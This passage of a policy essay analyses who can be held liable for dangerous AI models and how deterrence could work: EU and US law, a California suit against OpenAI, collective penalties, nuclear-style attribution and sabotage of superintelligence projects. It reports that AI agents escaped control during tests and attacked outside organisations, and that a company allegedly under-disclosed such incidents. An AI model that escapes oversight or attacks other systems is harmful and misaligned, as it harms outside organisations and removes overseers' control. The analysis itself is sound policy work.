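Punishing the fine-tuner is the fairest choice and leaves useful open models alone, but it is the hardest for investigators. A provenance test leads to the base model, which anyone could have downloaded, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Threatening fine-tuners therefore works best when they are identifiable companies with customers and something to lose.

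A host can remove a file and may have records that identify the uploader. Since a few sites store most shared models, a government would have few companies to supervise. But a host that earns almost nothing from any one model has good reason to delete whatever looks risky, including much useful work. Leakers can also avoid hosts altogether, as when LLaMA spread through a torrent, which has no central host to punish.

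Compute providers are best placed to act before a large training run. Few companies can supply 10,000 chips, they usually have money, and they can refuse service before any harm occurs. They are poor choices to hold responsible for small jobs, such as removing a model's safety training, because they would have to examine huge numbers of ordinary customers to find the dangerous ones. Reading customers' data would reveal more, but would also expose hospitals' and banks' secrets. This suggests holding compute providers responsible for checking who is behind their largest customers, not for everything that happens on their chips.

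### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a model's "provider", roughly whoever develops or commissions a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), when a developer uploads its model to a repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. The rule also covers developers outside the EU, most of whom must appoint a representative in the EU.

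Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It excuses developers from some paperwork if they release a model's weights openly, unless the model is in this group.

Fine-tuners become providers only if they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that they used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which would cost about $14 million at the price assumed for Orchid's training run. Someone who spent $200 removing the model's safeguards would fall far below the threshold, and someone who merged two models might do no training at all.

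If fine-tuners can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. One of its reasons for setting it is that base developers cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's risks. This seems to leave base developers responsible for anticipating smaller modifications, including most attempts to remove safeguards.

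The threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that a modification below it had significantly changed a model's risks. That would depart from its *General FAQ*, which says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office prefers to discuss compliance with companies before using its formal powers.

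California and New York also focus on large developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and due to take effect in January 2027. An individual fine-tuner would fall far below the revenue threshold, and neither law makes hosts or cloud companies responsible for their customers' models.

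In the United States, hosts have some protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The law has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, and it is unsettled whether it covers a file of model weights. A company that rents out chips for training may have less protection because it is not obviously publishing anything, but ordinary negligence law seldom requires a business to control its customers.

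Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts are not liable for illegal material unless they know about it and fail to remove it promptly. They have no general duty to search for it. A government could therefore pressure a host by notifying it about the grid model, but only if the file itself were illegal. A model can be dangerous without being illegal, which may be why the companies behind leaked models have relied on copyright notices.

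### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face, under general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to make each of two OpenAI entities pay $2,500 per violation.

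If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the civil penalties would come to only $400,000. It could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

OpenAI is a strong target on all four criteria. It trained the models and ran the tests, could have isolated them better, has admitted its role, and has money and a reputation to protect. These facts favour developer liability, so a victory for California would not settle who should pay when a stranger fine-tunes a developer's open model. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

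An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Suing only the company that came forward could make others less willing to come forward.

But California also accuses OpenAI of concealment. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If courts punish companies more for hiding incidents than for having them, the suit could encourage disclosure.

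A state can also pursue a company's managers. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Kraakman's survey suggests that personal liability is most useful against companies with too little money to pay damages, because rich companies usually insure their managers or cover their costs. Personal liability could therefore matter more for a front company like Lantern than for OpenAI.

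### The EU's inquiry

The EU's inquiry tests whether a developer's duties begin before release. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, including whether any of them were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal investigations. It could open them in December or January.

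The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The guidelines partly support both sides. They treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, which probably does not describe a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. But a developer may have to notify the Commission about a very large model before training is complete, so some duties begin before release. The other OpenAI model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale the same month, which makes the exemption harder to claim for it.

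If the exemption covers such tests, the EU will have little power over a dangerous project until its developer releases something, which may be too late if the model can break into other companies' systems during testing.

### Where the law stops

None of these laws helps much if nobody can identify the fine-tuner. The Commission might decide that whoever made the grid model had become its provider, but it couldn't fine them without knowing who they were. A host's upload records might identify them, unless they used a stolen account.

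The AI Act also has a gap for stolen models. If a thief posts a private model that Company A never sold, then on a plain reading neither is its provider, because the thief did not develop it and Company A did not put it on the market. Giving a model away can count as putting it on the market, but only as part of a commercial activity, which an anonymous post may not be. Prosecutors who found the thief could still charge them with hacking or theft.

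A court in California or the EU can order a host to remove a file if the host has staff or money within the court's reach. A host in an uncooperative country can ignore the order. Governments can tell internet companies to block the host's site, but people who have already downloaded the file can share it elsewhere.

Copying limits what any order can achieve. If 5,000 people download the grid model and a government manages to get 99% of them to delete it, 50 copies remain, and one is enough to restart the spread. The government can still prosecute anyone who uses a copy to attack a grid, but it would first have to attribute the attack, and the attacker could be anyone who kept the file.

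## Threats that do not need a single named culprit

A government that can't tell who released or used a dangerous model can still threaten to penalise everyone who might be responsible, penalise whoever let the model escape, or disable dangerous projects before they produce a model.

### Making the whole group pay

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which total output is visible but each member's effort is not. Suppose ten partners each choose whether to do work that costs them 6 and adds 10 to the firm's revenue. If they split the revenue equally, each partner gets back only 1 of the 10 they add, so nobody works. Suppose instead that an outsider takes all the revenue whenever it falls short of 100. If the other nine work, the tenth gets 10 by working and nothing by shirking, so the tenth works too. Nobody has to find out who shirked, because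 everyone loses their pay if anyone shirks.

A government could penalize AI developers as a group. Suppose five developers each deposit $100 million, and the government keeps all five deposits if a forbidden model appears and nobody can tell whose it is. A developer that released such a model would be certain to lose $100 million, even if it was unlikely to be identified. The deposits would also give developers a reason to watch one another and report what they see.

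But a developer keeps its deposit only if all the others behave too. If each of the other four has a 5% chance of releasing a forbidden model, an honest developer keeps its deposit 81% of the time, so honesty saves it $81 million on average. That average falls to $57 million with 12 developers and $8 million with 50. A shared penalty therefore also gets weaker as the number of suspects grows, because good behaviour protects each developer less. Similarly, if one of Holmström's partners expects somebody else to shirk, he expects to lose the pay anyway and has no reason to work.

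The obvious objection to collective punishment is that it harms innocent developers. If one of 50 developers were the culprit, the government would have to punish 49 innocent companies, and it might not follow through. Collecting deposits from developers in advance makes the threat easier to carry out, but states are unlikely to give such deposits to a rival. A country that sanctioned ten others for the act of one would probably unite them against it.

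### Hunters and drug companies

American courts have sometimes held several defendants liable when any of them could have caused the harm, under conditions that limit the unfairness. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not caused the injury. Both had fired carelessly, so the court placed the burden of proof on them rather than on Summers, who had done nothing wrong.

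The four firms that held licensed copies in the posted-file case could be in a similar position. If all four had ignored a rule to log access to the weights, a court could hold all four liable for the leak. A firm that had kept good logs could use them to clear itself. This is probably the best use of a shared penalty, since every firm can avoid it by keeping the logs that investigators need.

The same court dealt with many more possible culprits in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Judith Sindell had developed cancer, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made those pills.

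To see how this might work for AI, suppose three companies sell identical copies of a hacking tool. Criminals use the tool in 100 attacks, each of which does $1 million of damage. Victims can identify the tool but not the seller, and each company's customers carry out attacks in proportion to its sales. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a company screened its customers and halved their attacks.

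| Company | Share of sales | Payment | Harm prevented by screening | Company's own saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| B | 30% | $30 million | $15 million | $4.5 million |
| C | 20% | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million |

Each company pays an amount equal to the harm its customers caused. But a company that screens its customers gets only part of the benefit, because the other companies also pay less. Company A would not spend $15 million on screening that prevented $25 million of damage. It would do so if investigators could trace every attack to a seller. With 50 equal companies, each would save only 2% of the cost of the harm it prevented.

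Company C could also use the rule to hurt its rivals. If it knowingly sold the tool to a gang that did $50 million of damage, C would pay $10 million, and A and B would pay $40 million between them. A thief with no market share could sell the tool to the same gang and pay nothing, while all three companies paid for the damage.

Market share is also a poor measure of responsibility when products differ. The companies in Sindell's case made DES to the same formula, but one company's AI model may be far more dangerous than another's. A developer that gives its model away has no sales from which to calculate a market share.

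### Holding the source responsible

A narrower threat applies only to whoever let dangerous material escape. Nuclear strategists developed this idea because terrorists who are willing to die have little to fear from retaliation. Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, proposed "expanded deterrence", in which the United States would threaten states that deliberately or accidentally supply terrorists with nuclear weapons or materials. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposed a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists had used.

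Threats that do not need a single named culprit make it less important to establish intent. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, considers it extremely unlikely that investigators could be certain whether a state's leaders had authorised a transfer. If a government punished only deliberate transfers, a guilty state could say that thieves had taken the material. An AI company that had secretly released its own model could also say that the model was stolen.

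The threat does require investigators to find the source. Nuclear forensics compares a sample's characteristics with those of known materials. Investigators can also work by elimination. According to MIT Technology Review, US intelligence agencies reportedly attributed some uranium to North Korea after ruling out other known sources. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* quotes a 2018 US strategy that made quick and accurate attribution a requirement for deterring states from supporting terrorists who seek such weapons.

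Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state that did so could not expect to stay hidden. They found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. The Belfer Center's summary of their research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a figure of 73% for all high-casualty attacks. Investigators relied mostly on intercepted calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies, and tried harder when more people had died.

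These percentages measure how often investigators identified a terrorist group, not the state behind it. Lieber and Press link the group to a state by relying on a short list of suspects. Few states sponsor terrorism, most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material for one. But a leaked AI model could have a dozen plausible sources. A lone employee can also leak it without the phone calls and travel that expose terrorist groups.

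Other researchers have been less confident even about nuclear material. In 2007, Caitlin Talmadge questioned how much deterrence could depend on tracing it. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also considers the prospects uncertain and recommends that the United States keep its response deliberately ambiguous. *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* finds that the technology is well developed but not foolproof, and that it currently deters little. Lieber and Press reply that officials weaken deterrence when they publicly complain about gaps in forensics, because enemies may then overestimate their chance of staying anonymous.

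No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, so nobody can test these views directly. The closest evidence may be Iran's decision not to give chemical weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it sponsors. Litwak, in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, attributes this restraint to fear of a devastating response. But he also points out that a state that hands over a weapon gives up control of it, which could be reason enough to keep it.

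### Weights compared with uranium

Leaked weights can be very easy to match to their source if investigators have both the leaked file and a reference copy, because a test like Zhu and colleagues' leaves almost no chance of a coincidental match with an unrelated model. For both model weights and nuclear material, the difficulty is getting the reference. Levi describes incomplete databases as a fundamental limit on US nuclear forensics, and the Arms Control Association's *Before the Day After* predicts that states will resist sharing data about their stocks. Russia and the United States hold nearly 87% of the world's separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so a catalogue from those two countries alone would cover most of it.

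A few companies train most of the largest AI models. A government could require them to give a neutral examiner a fingerprint of each model before any model leaked. Holding fingerprints would be safer than holding the weights, since a store of every company's weights would be an attractive target for thieves.

A match may still lead to the wrong party. States sometimes hold nuclear material that another state produced, so the Arms Control Association article suggests that investigators look for the "last legal owner" as well as the producer. For AI, the last legal owner might be a firm that licensed the model. Investigators could identify that firm from the file only if the developer had marked each copy.

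A good inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. After the first leak, anyone with a copy can pass it on, so the person who does the damage may be several steps removed from the developer's security lapse. If the developer published the weights, there was no leak, and any penalty would have to be for the decision to publish.

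### Would a threatened company report a theft?

The main objection to punishing the source is that it gives the victim of a theft a reason to hide it. Levi imagines leaders who discover that nuclear material is missing. Other countries could help them look for it, but if those countries have threatened to retaliate, the leaders can only hope that nobody traces the material to them, and reporting the theft would reveal where it came from.

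Levi therefore recommends that the United States rule out retaliation against Russia or Pakistan for a theft. He thinks the threat would add little to their motivation to prevent one, since both already fear a terrorist bomb in their own capitals. AI companies also have a strong reason to protect their weights, which are worth a lot of money, but most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

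Levi makes an exception for North Korea, partly because its leaders might sell nuclear material deliberately and partly because he thinks the United States can trace North Korean material fairly well. North Korea would therefore gain less by keeping a theft secret.

A developer's incentive to disclose the theft of an AI model depends on what the thief does with it. If somebody posts the stolen weights on a public website, a provenance test will probably identify the developer, so it has little to gain by saying nothing. If an intelligence service steals the weights and uses them privately, there is no public file to test, and silence may protect the developer indefinitely. A warning would be especially valuable in the second case, because banks and power companies could strengthen their defences before the thief used the model against them.

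A lower penalty for companies that report quickly would help, provided it is less than they expect to lose by staying silent.

A government could instead punish only the failure to report. Levi rejects this for states because it would be very hard to determine whether officials in a country like Pakistan had known about a theft. A court could more easily determine what a company under its jurisdiction had known, since it could demand internal messages and question staff.

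Governments can also act on poor security before a theft leads to an attack. Levi suggests making arms sales to Pakistan depend on its nuclear security. The Arms Control Association article proposes tracing any nuclear material that police seize from smugglers and putting the facility it came from on a watch list. An AI regulator could inspect how companies guard their model weights and fine those with weak security, whether or not a theft has occurred. Companies would then have less reason to hide a theft.

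### Disabling the project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a threat against the project itself. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build such a system alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. States would begin by spying on the project. They could then covertly tamper with its training data or weights, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

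Sabotage doesn't require the attacker to know who owns the project. If a foreign government learned that Orchid's training run in Malaysia was dangerous, but didn't know that Orchid was behind it, it could still stop the run by cutting the power to the hall. A threat to sabotage all such projects would also apply to developers the government had never heard of. But the power cut would affect innocent tenants too, and Malaysia might treat it as an act of war.

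The saboteur still has to find the project and judge that it is dangerous, and many data centres could be suspects. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, one of which hosts a dangerous project. A rival's monitoring flags the dangerous one 90% of the time and each ordinary one 5% of the time. On average it will flag about five ordinary centres, so any flagged centre has only a 15% chance of being the dangerous one. If inspectors could clear 90 of the ordinary centres, a flagged centre among the remaining ten would have a 67% chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections so that states don't sabotage data centres that merely run consumer services.

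In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe one another well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised American officials in January 2025. Spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to report it. Spying could also provoke a conflict, because an operation that monitors a rival's progress can also steal its secrets. Arnold also warns of false alarms, such as when a state stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and a rival thinks it is pursuing superintelligence.

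Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that states can deter one another without precise red lines, as they already do with cyberattacks on power grids.

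This reply is fair as a comparison with an unregulated race, but it doesn't make it any easier to judge when an AI project is dangerous, which is much harder than recognising a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could approach superintelligence by small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

Another objection is that a state may lose little by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it. Suppose a project costs a state 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage is the only penalty, the state will go ahead unless its rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to divert money from research to protecting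 its project. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would also have better grounds for stronger action.

### Who carried out the sabotage?

MAIM reduces the need to identify a project's owner, but the owner may want to know who sabotaged the project. Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and think it is missing in the case of AI. An AI system could imitate another country's code and methods, and a swarm of AI agents might have no clear operator to punish.

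Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, states disable an AI project before it becomes a threat. The risk of sabotage can therefore discourage a developer even if the developer could never find out who sabotaged its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project anonymously, since a broken cooling system delays training regardless of who broke it. They also argue that limited early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but anonymous sabotage is a poor warning. The rival will understand it only if it realises that somebody attacked it, and can negotiate only if it knows with whom. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, which gives saboteurs cover. The developer might blame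 a software fault, much as the Iranians blamed faulty parts for the damage Stuxnet did.

Poor attribution may also make sabotage more tempting and more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of American retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons, could deter China from attacking a US project. China would have less to fear if it expected to stay hidden, but the United States might then retaliate against the wrong country. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney describes one way China could stay hidden, by covertly hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its grid connection. Police might catch the criminals without learning who had paid them.

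Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage US development enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plan that is fairly likely to succeed at each step can still probably fail overall.

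### A project, a leak and an anonymous derivative

Once somebody has released a model, there is no longer a project to disable, and destroying the data centre that trained it would not affect the copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping advanced chips and dangerous weights away from terrorists, rather than relying on MAIM to stop them from using AI.

MAIM could even make leaks more likely. The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes stealing a rival's weights. Each theft would create another copy, which could be leaked by the thief's staff or by anyone who broke into the thief's computers. Investigators of a later leak would then have more suspects.

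The table compares the three approaches for a large training project, a leak of private weights, and an anonymously posted dangerous derivative of an open-weight model.

| | Project under way | Leak of private weights | Anonymous derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared penalty | Possible if only a few developers could afford the project | Works best if the suspects all broke the same security rule | Almost anyone could be a suspect |
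| Punishing the source | No model has escaped yet | A match can lead to the developer, but the threat may discourage reporting | Leads to a developer that may have published the model lawfully |
| Disabling the project | Can work if the site is known and the danger is clear | Too late once copies have spread | The training may be too small to find, and the file is already public |

Models altered by anonymous developers are the hardest case. A government could not collect deposits from everyone who might alter an open-weight model, so the base developer is the only party it can easily find. A large enough penalty on base developers for dangerous derivatives would effectively ban publishing capable models openly.
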